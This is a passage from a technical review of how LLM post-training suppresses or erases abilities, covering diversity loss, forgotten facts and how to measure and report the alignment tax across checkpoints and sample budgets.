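Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, use a round of DPO to recover distinct valid answers. The post-trained model rewrites base-model responses to produce part of the training data, so the training may put lost answers back. Zhang and colleagues do no training and instead replace a block of the post-trained model's layers with the base model's, using 6 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 11 in Gemma-2-9B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. When asked for random digits and letters, they chose the block that gave the widest spread while still following the instructions. The hybrids gave more varied stories,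 answers and math solutions while keeping quality high. However, as with the averaged checkpoints in the Countdown study, the variety may come from the restored base layers.

The Olmo 3 models provide a large-scale version of the experiment. Retraining the collapsed Think checkpoint to produce the Instruct line restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. But the retraining used 2.2 million new examples, more than enough to teach a model new answers, so the restored variety may have been newly learned.

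MBPP would allow a cleaner test, because its answers can be checked automatically and the correct ones became much less varied. Researchers could ask the final Think model for 16 programs that solve a problem in different ways, keep those that pass the tests, and see whether their structural variety returns to the base model's level. The request should not hint at any particular solution, and the base model should get the same one, with a few unrelated examples to show it what to do. The comparison should cover only problems that both models solve at least twice.

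If prompting fails, the next step is to fine-tune the Think model on a few hundred sets of its own most varied correct answers to *other* problems. This would teach it to vary its answers without showing it any of the missing ones. If either step worked, it would mean the narrowing on those problems was mostly habit. If neither did, it would be more likely that the model had lost the ability to produce the missing answers, especially if the same fine-tuning made the base model's answers more varied.

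## Whether facts are erased or only harder to reach

A model that loses one method for solving a problem may be able to use another, but it can rarely work out a forgotten fact, such as which company makes a particular product, by reasoning alone. The best evidence suggests that further training both suppresses and erases facts, at different speeds, and that much of the early loss is suppression.

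### Counting lost answers one at a time

Harmon and colleagues counted the questions that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right, because gains can hide losses in an average score. They covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks.

Luck causes some of these changes, so the researchers subtract an estimate of it. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. Guessing produces *k* − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so a model with accuracy *a* is right by luck on a share (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions. If its accuracy after training is *b*, the share that goes from right to wrong by chance is

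chance losses = [(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1)] × (1 − *b*)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%. Before the drop, the model was right by luck on 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after the drop gives 2%, and subtracting this from raw forgetting gives corrected forgetting of 8%. The paper gives about 6% for the same example, which doesn't follow from its formula.

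The correction is probably too small. It assumes that the model is no more likely to miss a question it once guessed correctly than any other question. If the model still doesn't know the answer, it will guess wrong 75% of the time, not 30%, and chance losses come to 5%. The count also errs in the other direction, because a model that forgets an answer will still guess it correctly a quarter of the time, and those facts aren't counted as lost.

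The table shows corrected figures for instruction tuning, as percentages of the questions in each group.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B: lost | Gained | Qwen2.5 32B: lost | Gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Math | 4.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
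| All groups | 8.2 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Harmon and colleagues call this low-to-moderate forgetting, highest in culture and knowledge. Base models trained to reason showed a similar pattern. QwQ-32B, for example, lost correct answers on 5.4% of all questions and 15.7% of those on culture.

The group names are misleading, however. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending movies. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Questions on history, law and geography are in the liberal arts group, where losses and gains were close to equal. So the peaks don't show that post-training damages factual knowledge more than other abilities.

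Some of the losses aren't lost knowledge. Two models trained to reason about code lost 15% and 18% of the questions, partly because they replied with a number instead of an option's letter or put the answer inside Python code. Qwen2.5 models with further pretraining on code seemed to forget a great deal when tested with a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. Random variation seems to be a smaller problem, at least in large models. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had apparently barely changed, lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%.

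These counts make it likely that ordinary post-training costs a model some answers, though not necessarily the facts behind them.

### A fast collapse after learning new facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trace the idea of hidden facts in language models to two earlier papers. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reversed some forgetting by training briefly on a few old examples, and called this kind of loss *spurious forgetting*.

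The damage can also happen very fast. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small language models on made-up biographies and then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models became much worse at predicting facts about the original people, although they had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the drop worse. Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data made the final drop smaller but didn't prevent the initial one.

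The models' attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, hardly changed. The researchers also reproduced the main results in a small network without attention. They concluded that the damage was in the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table from subjects to facts, and they described the old knowledge as erased. But they measured how well the models predicted the right answers, which gets worse whether a fact is erased or only outranked by a wrong answer.

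### How training can hide facts and then reveal them

Palit and colleagues, whose team includes Zucchet, built a very small model of this process. It stores each fact as a *key*, which stands for the subject, and a *value*, which stands for the answer. Each key has the form

*key* = √α × *μ* + √(1 − α) × *e*

All keys share the vector *μ*, while *e* is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies a key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length (*normalization*), and turns it into a probability for each answer.

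The researchers split the possible answers into two halves. They first taught the network facts with answers in both halves, then fine-tuned it on new facts with answers only in the second half. Recall of the old facts with answers in the first half went through three phases.

*Collapse.* Each update for a new fact also moves the hidden states of old facts, in proportion to how much their keys overlap. Since all keys share *μ*, the overlap is about α for every pair, and

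rate of change of an old hidden state ≈ −α × δ

Here δ is the direction in which errors on the new facts grow fastest, averaged over those facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together toward the half that contains the new answers. Answers in that half then outrank answers from the first half, but the old states keep almost the same positions relative to one another.

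*Recovery.* After normalization, every hidden state has the same length, so a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part that tells one fact from another. If *s* is the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual part, then

rate of change of *s* ∝ α × σ × (σ*G* − *sD*) / (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2)

*G* measures how much the shared direction favors the right answers to the new facts, and *D* measures how much the new facts' individual parts favor them. At first the individual parts favor wrong answers, so *D* is negative and the shift grows. Once the network has learned the new facts, *D* is positive and *G* is close to zero, so the shift shrinks and the old answers return.

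Old facts also erode because keys overlap a little by chance, so each update moves every old fact slightly, in a different direction for each fact. Training never reverses these movements, and they accumulate.

At the low point, the network recalled 17% of the first-half facts. The researchers then subtracted the average change in answer scores across those facts from each fact's scores, which brought recall to 100%. The same correction applied to every fact can't supply their individual answers, so the network must have kept them. When the team removed normalization, recall never recovered. When the new answers came from both halves, recall fell slowly instead of collapsing.

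### Facts that return without rehearsal

The same three phases appeared in an eight-layer language model that Palit and colleagues trained on biographies of 4,000 made-up people and then fine-tuned on 500 new ones. The new biographies used only half of the possible answers. At the low point, the model recalled only 12% of the old facts whose answers were in the other half. But for 86% of those facts, it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in that half. Identifying one answer among all the possibilities takes seven or eight bits, and only one of those bits is needed to identify the correct half, so most of the information was still in the model.

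A version with feed-forward layers dropped to 53%, recovered to 93% and then fell to 75%. The recovery is the best evidence that these facts were suppressed, because the model was fine-tuned only on new made-up people and couldn't have relearned facts about the earlier ones from that data.

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on 422 real facts, of which it initially recalled 87%. They fine-tuned it in one set of runs on invented people with random employers, cities, countries and languages, and in another on real products and their manufacturers. They also tried undoing part of the fine-tuning by removing the top *singular direction* of the change in each of 112 weight matrices. A singular direction is a simple pattern of change in a matrix, and the top one accounts for more of the change than any other.

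| New facts | Fine-tuning step | Old facts recalled | With top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

By step 400, removing the top direction restored about two-thirds of the loss with invented people and three-quarters of the loss with real products. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Removing the top direction also made the model worse at the new facts, but the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones. This suggests that the edit did more than rewind the training.

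Without the edit, recall recovered only in the runs with invented people. Palit and colleagues attribute this to product names, which often hint at what kind of company makes the product. Because of these hints, they argue, the shared shift keeps helping the model with the new facts, so training does not push the model to reverse it. They acknowledge that the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways.

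Finding the top direction requires the original weights, so the edit doesn't count as recovery from the trained model alone. The recovery without an edit doesn't need those weights, but it was much smaller, raising recall from 28% to 38% and regaining about a sixth of the loss. The evidence that facts are only hidden is therefore considerably stronger for the biographies than for OLMo.

OLMo's recall also rose briefly, from 87% to about 93%, before it fell. For every fact it newly got right, the model had already ranked the right answer above all other possible answers, but below some continuation that wasn't an answer. These gains came from selection, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

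### Why similar names do more damage

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, how to answer questions, or both. Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions that it could already answer and 8,000 that it could not. Accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. When they left out the unfamiliar questions, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts, not from learning to answer questions.

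The team found two ways to limit the drop in accuracy on known facts. Updating only the attention layers kept that accuracy at 93%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. *Self-distillation* penalizes the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it, and its accuracy on the known facts fell by only about 2 points.

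To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena," from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 new facts, the team tried names that were partly random. The more the model's internal representations of the new names resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot.

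This makes it unlikely that the model simply ran out of room, since it learned a million coded places with little loss. The researchers' explanation is close to the one that Palit and colleagues give for erosion. Learning a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the overlap between the two subjects, and many small disturbances add up:

chance of forgetting ≈ *g*(*m* / (η × √(*M* × *r* / *d*)))

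*M* is the number of new facts, *r* is the average squared overlap with the old fact's subject, η is the learning rate and *d* is the number of dimensions in the representation. The margin, *m*, is how far the right answer's score was above the next-highest score before fine-tuning. The function *g* falls as its input rises, so forgetting increases with the number of new facts and their overlap with the old one, and decreases with the margin.

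Both groups also distinguish between a bias that fades as the model learns the new facts and smaller effects that persist. But Kaplan and colleagues saw accuracy on the old facts level off without recovering, as one would expect from the runs on real products. They acknowledge that some of the errors may be failures of recall, so their results explain what causes the wrong answers but don't show that the facts are gone.

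### Whether rare facts go first

As described in earlier sections, the problems a base model seldom solved were the ones it was most likely to stop solving after RLVR. If rare facts are also lost first, post-training may do more harm to knowledge of small languages, minor court cases or uncommon diseases than an average score suggests.

In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of knowledge that appears rarely in the training text, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) assert that RLHF has this effect. They argue that the reward model learns mostly from examples about common subjects, so the trained model avoids mistakes on obscure questions by hedging or declining to answer. That is plausible, but the fact may still be stored in a model that declines to answer. Badhe and colleagues also note that nucleus sampling can block the right answer to a question about a rare fact.

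Kaplan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, although they sorted facts by how reliably the model knew them rather than by how often the facts appeared in the training text. They asked each question with 20 different sets of examples in the prompt. The table gives approximate accuracy on facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

| How the model answered at first | Before the decline | After learning new facts | After training on known facts only |
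|---|---|---|---|
| Right with every prompt | 93% | 80% | 95% |
| Right with some prompts | 64% | 43% | 60% |
| Right answer never its top choice | 15–17% | 14% | 4–5% |

Accuracy on partly known facts fell by 21 points, a third of its starting level, while accuracy on firmly known facts fell by 13 points, or about a seventh. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar difference. The formula predicts this because a partly known answer has only a small lead over the alternatives. The same disturbance can therefore change a partly known answer but not a firmly known one, so the partly known facts may not be more damaged in the weights.

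The last row is surprising because training on familiar facts alone cut accuracy on the weakest ones by more than two-thirds, even though no new facts could interfere with them. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-known facts makes weak ones harder to retrieve. If so, post-training could hide obscure knowledge without teaching the model anything new.

A study of gene terms seems to support the opposite conclusion. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology, with their code numbers. Before fine-tuning, the model knew 43 of the 800 codes tested, and it got 24 of those wrong at least once over 20 epochs. Known codes that were in the training data went wrong at about a tenth of the rate of those that weren't. The model counted as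 having *latent knowledge* of a term if at least one of 50 random samples had given the right code. Neither latent knowledge nor a term's popularity significantly predicted which codes the model would lose.

With only 43 facts, the study could easily have missed an effect. Codes that were one standard deviation more frequent in the medical literature went wrong at about a third of the rate, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.10 to 1.16, which includes 1, or no effect. The test of latent knowledge is even less informative. All 43 codes were the model's top choice at the start, so most probably also appeared in 50 samples, leaving few codes without latent knowledge for comparison. The study also counted a code as lost after a single wrong answer, even if the model later got it right.

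There is fairly good evidence that shaky knowledge fails first. Rare facts are more likely to be shaky, so they plausibly fail first too, but none of these studies measures whether they do after full post-training.

### How far this resembles real post-training

Most of these experiments teach a model hundreds or thousands of isolated facts, which is not the usual purpose of post-training. Kaplan and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on facts outside the training data ended 7.4 points below the highest value in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below the base model. Both losses are much smaller than the 15-point loss in the main experiment. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the base model, and the model was no worse as an assistant.

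Reinforcement learning may do even less damage. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a 41.6% win rate against GPT-4 in a test of chat responses. Its win rate fell to between 0% and 23.5% after SFT on one of three narrower tasks, but stayed between 41.2% and 43.1% after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The test measures the quality of responses, not memory for facts, but the difference suggests that results from SFT may not apply to RLVR.

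The sudden collapse may also be unusual in practice. In the biographies, it appeared only when all the new answers came from one half of the possibilities. Real post-training data cover many subjects, so the updates may partly cancel out and leave mainly slow forgetting. However, assistant-style responses have much in common, and nobody in these studies tested whether that common style produces a similar shift. The losses that Harmon and colleagues counted could therefore be a mixture of forgotten facts, facts that are only harder to reach, and answers in the wrong format.

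### Retraining on half of the lost facts

Researchers could separate these possibilities in a model whose pretraining text is public, such as one from the Olmo family. They would count how often each fact appears in that text, then choose rare and common facts that the base model recalls equally reliably. After each stage of post-training, they would ask about every fact in several phrasings and let the model answer freely, so that they didn't mistake trouble with multiple-choice formats for forgetting. If the model lost more of the rare facts, rarity itself would matter, and not only because base models tend to recall rare facts less reliably.

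To check whether the lost facts were still in the weights, the researchers could retrain the final model on half of them and test it on the other half. The facts would have to be unrelated, so that learning one couldn't teach another. Palit and colleagues did something similar in their small network by mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the fine-tuning. At the low point, the network recalled 50% of the other old facts, compared with 17% without this rehearsal. After longer training, the benefit was much smaller (62% compared with 54%), because rehearsing some facts did little to stop the erosion of others.

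After the same retraining, researchers should also test the model on facts that the base model never knew. Any improvement on those would come from better guessing, so they could subtract it from the improvement on the lost facts. If accuracy on the untrained half of the lost facts rose by much more, those facts had been suppressed. If it didn't, and no change of prompt helped either, erasure would be the more likely explanation.

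## How each reading changes the account of the alignment tax

The losses in math, writing and factual recall can be read in four ways. Post-training may have erased the abilities, suppressed them, removed only behaviors that were already rare, or removed only errors. Each reading implies a different alignment tax, since restoring a suppressed ability takes some effort, while losing errors may add nothing to the tax. The measured tax also depends on which model is used as the baseline and how many answers are allowed per problem, and researchers have never agreed on either.

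### From a prompt to forgetting

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement of the tax without any training. They compared the same models with and without a long prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. On two tests of Python coding, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so the researchers wrote of alignment "bonuses" as well as taxes. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so any ability lost this way was suppressed and would return if the prompt were deleted. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but small changes in the test's formatting affected scores much more.

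In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used "alignment tax" to mean a loss caused by training. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with RLHF and found that it scored lower than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. They worried that such a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable". Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced the losses and worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

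Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, equated the tax with forgetting and changed the baseline for measuring it. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, applied RLHF, and measured losses relative to the fine-tuned model, so their figure omits any losses from the fine-tuning itself. As RLHF went on, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting. It beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data.

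### What recent papers count

The starting point for measuring the alignment tax varies between papers. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus the safety-trained model's score. *Safety Tax* (2025) instead starts from models that had already learned to reason. Safety training cut their average reasoning accuracy by 7.09% when the dataset included written reasoning, and by 30.91% when it consisted of direct refusals.

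The direct refusals also made the models safer, so those two figures measure capability losses at different levels of safety. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, suggests measuring the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target, either on a fixed set of tests or as an equivalent amount of training compute. That would make methods comparable, though Canale's own experiments measure how much training is needed to reach the target, not the capability lost.

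Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a method for making reasoning models safer, use this definition:

safety tax = max(average reasoning score before safety training − score after, 0)

The "before" model has already been through reasoning training, so the measured tax excludes solutions that earlier RLVR removed. Negative values are set to zero, so any bonus counts as a tax of zero.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats "safety tax" and "alignment tax" as the same thing, and says that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" lower general performance. That is too strong a claim about alignment training in general. Canale cites an experiment in which RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey,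 notes that studies of the tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety, user preference and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

### Does RLVR belong in the account?

Many of the disputed losses come from RLVR, which mostly trains a model to solve problems and has little to do with its values. Whether these losses should count toward the alignment tax depends on what the estimate is for.

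LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on the Aligned blog, divides this cost into lower performance, development expenses and time before release. Like the LessWrong definition, it uses an unaligned baseline, against which it measures performance. It gives the same reason for concern as Ouyang and colleagues: a high tax discourages developers from adopting alignment methods.

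By that standard, most capability losses from RLVR don't count toward the alignment tax. A developer with no interest in safety would still use RLVR to raise math and code scores, so the unaligned alternative would have the same losses.

The training method can't settle the question by itself, though. Sun and colleagues use the RLVR algorithm GRPO to teach models to recognize and refuse harmful requests, and they mix math and coding problems into the same updates. To isolate the cost of the safety part, they compare each joint update with one that trains on reasoning alone. For one small step, the difference in reasoning score is approximately

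tax of one step ≈ −η × (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ)

where η is the learning rate and *g*ₛ and *g*ᵣ are the gradients for safety and reasoning. When the two conflict, their product is negative and the safety training costs the model some reasoning. The method removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient. This protects the average score on a batch of reasoning problems, at least for small steps, but individual problems can still get worse.

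The same comparison would work for a whole training pipeline. Suppose a base model scores 60, RLVR alone would raise it to 80, and RLVR with safety training raises it to 76. The tax is −16 relative to the base model, but 4 relative to the RLVR-only model a less careful developer would have built. The second figure better indicates whether developers will be tempted to skip safety training. But a user who needs an ability that RLVR removed is worse off whatever the developer's motive, so the RLVR losses need reporting too, perhaps as a "post-training loss" alongside the tax.

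In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the term "RLVR tax" for some other side effects. These are overconfidence, fewer admissions of ignorance, weaker instruction following, and greater safety and privacy risks from long written reasoning. They call the tax neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained with reinforcement learning, left only 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was about the same (17.4% and 17.1%), so many of the extra answers were probably wrong. This harms people who ask once and trust the reply, but pass@*k* can't detect it because it scores an unanswered question the same as a wrong answer.

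### One model, many taxes

Two training runs on Countdown, a number puzzle whose solutions a program can list in full, show how much the measured alignment tax depends on the choices behind it. In the table, which uses scores published by Zhou and Li, the tax is the percentage of problems solved at the starting checkpoint minus the percentage solved at the end of the run, so positive figures are losses. The GRPO run ends at step 450 and the PPO run at step 275.

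| Run and starting checkpoint | Tax at *k* = 1 | *k* = 64 | *k* = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, from step 25 | −30.8 | 6.3 | 12.9 |
| PPO, from the base model | −28.4 | −30.0 | −15.7 |
| PPO, from step 25 | −28.0 | −15.8 | 3.1 |
| PPO, from step 50 | −23.4 | 12.4 | 21.1 |
| PPO, from step 150 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

In the GRPO run, a user who takes the model's first answer gains 30.8 points, but one who can check 256 answers loses 12.9. More than 90% of the model's answers were in the right format by step 25, so better formatting explains little of the gain. With 256 samples per problem, the final model solves 62.1%, slightly fewer than the 63.3% that the step-25 model solves with 64, so it needs more than four times as many samples to match that result.

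The four PPO rows all describe the same final model. Its pass@256 is 15.7 points higher than the base model's but 21.1 points lower than the step 50 checkpoint's. Step 50 is a sensible starting point for studying how a model's solutions narrow, because the base model rarely used the required answer format. But step 50 also has the highest pass@256 of any checkpoint in the main results, so measuring from there gives the largest loss.

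The final model is worse at every *k* than the model at step 150. The last 125 steps don't seem to have helped on these measures, although this is a single run and 3.8 points is a small difference.

### What to charge, and to whom

Even with the checkpoint and *k* fixed, the four readings disagree about what counts as a cost.

| Reading | What to charge | Unit | Who bears it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
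| Erased | Each ability missing from the final weights | Lost items, plus the training needed to teach them again | Everyone who has only the final weights; developers who kept the base weights can go back to them | Prevent the loss by mixing in pretraining text or averaging weights; keep old checkpoints |
| Suppressed | The effort of getting each ability back | Bits of prompt or training data | One-answer users, and anyone who doesn't know what to ask for | Better prompts, supplied first steps, different sampling settings |
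| Only rare behaviors removed | Lower success over many attempts | Extra samples needed to match the starting model | Systems that search over many samples; one-answer users usually gain | Stop training earlier, or protect rare successes during training |
| Only errors removed | No lost ability, but possibly a lost warning sign | No lost correct answers | Systems that compare samples to spot mistakes | Leave the training alone and detect mistakes another way |

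The readings imply very different alignment taxes for the 33 Countdown problems that the PPO model solved at step 50 but not in 2,048 ordinary samples at step 275. If training erased the solutions, the tax is 33 lost problems. If training suppressed them, and naming a workable first number and operator is enough to bring each one back, the tax is at most 4 bits per problem, or 132 bits in all. If training only made rare successes rarer, the tax is extra samples, since the step-50 model solved each problem within 320 samples and the final model needs more than six times as many. The last reading would imply no tax, but it doesn't fit this case because the lost solutions were correct.

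Suppressing a capability can hurt ordinary users even when recovering it takes few bits. For example, Badhe and colleagues describe hedging on obscure subjects, which they call an "alignment tax". A researcher with the right prompt may still get the model to state a fact, but someone who asks once gets a vague reply.

A developer who kept the base weights can recover even an erased ability by running both models, but this takes more compute and often lowers accuracy. In the PPO run, drawing half of the samples from the step-50 checkpoint increased solution coverage but sharply lowered pass@1. Customers who can use a model only through a company's online service can't do this unless the company also offers the base model.

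Averaging old and new weights takes less compute because it leaves only one model to run, but the evidence for it is mixed. It was the best method Lin and colleagues tried. Harmon and colleagues, who counted the individual questions a model could no longer answer correctly, found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting. The conflict may come from the studies' different models and training, or from their scoring, since an average score can recover while the model still misses questions it used to get right.

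The change in the last row of the table can also be a loss, because varied mistakes can be useful. Some systems sample several answers and treat disagreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, calls the loss of this signal the alignment tax. For Qwen3-14B, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which all the sampled answers fell into one group, judged by shared word pairs, rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the post-trained one. On such questions, disagreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's token probabilities still carried a weak signal there, with an AUROC of 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5.

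This loss depends heavily on the training recipe. The share was 4.0% after DPO for Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, but only 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model trained with both DPO and RLVR.

### Gains that hide losses

Averages like the one Sun and colleagues use let gains on some questions offset losses on others. In the study by Harmon and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B went from right to wrong on 8.2% of the questions after instruction tuning, and from wrong to right on 11.0%. The net tax is −2.8 points, or zero if negative values are clipped, so the average shows no tax despite the losses.

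Netting gains against losses is reasonable when the questions are interchangeable. A company that gives a model many similar math problems mainly cares how many it solves. But facts aren't interchangeable. Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

They also calculate how much a model could have lost in the first place. On questions with *m* options, a model with accuracy *a* that guesses evenly when it doesn't know an answer really knows a share

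(*m* × *a* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

If a model guesses at random among four options when it can't answer a question, 80% accuracy means it can answer about 73% of the questions without guessing, and 40% accuracy means it can answer 20%. If each share fell by 8 points, the first model would lose about a ninth of the questions it could answer without guessing, and the second would lose two-fifths.

Another problem with clipping at zero is that the taxes don't add up across stages. In the PPO run at *k* = 256, the tax is zero from the base model to step 50 and 21.1 points from step 50 to the end, but zero from the base model to the end. Two teams could use the same formula on the same run and disagree about whether there was any tax.

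### Old knowledge counted as new

A separate error is to record a gain as new knowledge when post-training only made existing knowledge easier to draw out. Harmon and colleagues warn that many of the gains they measured are probably of this kind, because base models often need carefully written prompts before they show what they know. Counting such a gain as new ability credits post-training with something that pretraining supplied, and can offset a real loss.

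The Countdown base model is a likely example. It solved a problem on about 0.1% of attempts, and fewer than 3% of its answers were in the right format, so roughly 3% or more of the answers in that format were correct. At step 50, 5.1% of all samples were correct. Much of this fiftyfold rise in pass@1 may have come from learning to write answers that the checker could read. The comparison is rough because the base model's few readable answers may have been on easier problems.

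Memorized test questions can mislead in the same way. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem's text and checked whether they still answered correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58% of MATH-500 problems and for none from AIME 2025, a newer test. Its training data probably included much of MATH-500, so a higher MATH-500 score after RLVR might reflect better recall of memorized answers.

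Researchers can reduce this error by including a few worked examples in the base model's prompt, on unrelated problems, to teach it the answer format. They also need to work equally hard to elicit the post-trained model's abilities, or the ones it merely stopped showing will look erased.

### What a report of the tax should state

A report should name the starting checkpoint and explain why it was chosen. Where possible, it should compare the aligned model with both the base model and a model from the same pipeline without the alignment training. If the aim is to compare alignment methods, the models should also reach the same level of safety.

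It should then state *k* and the sampling settings, preferably with a curve over many values of *k*. Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR studies that would also work well here. It requires using the same sampling budget for both models and at least three random seeds, and reporting how many questions went unanswered and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. They found that the seed and sampling settings alone can move scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 by 3 to 5 points in either direction, so a tax of 2 points on one of those tests is weak evidence of a capability loss.

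The report should count lost and gained items separately and correct both counts for luck. It should also describe every attempt to recover the lost items, including how much help the model received and whether the method used any earlier weights. If nobody tried to reverse a loss, the report should label it "not recovered" rather than "erased", which would overstate the evidence.

For the PPO run, Zhou and Li published enough to fill in most of such a report.

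| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Step 50, because the base model rarely used the required format |
| Sampling | 320 samples per problem, temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 |
| Change in problems solved | Gain of 23.4 points at *k* = 1; loss of 21.1 at *k* = 256 |
| Problems lost and gained | 33 lost and none gained, out of 150 |
| Recovery without hints | None of the 33 solved in 2,048 ordinary samples each |
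| Recovery with a supplied start | Success on 17.6% of attempts, over 32 of the 33 problems |
| Recovery by fine-tuning the final weights | Not reported |
| Training runs | One |
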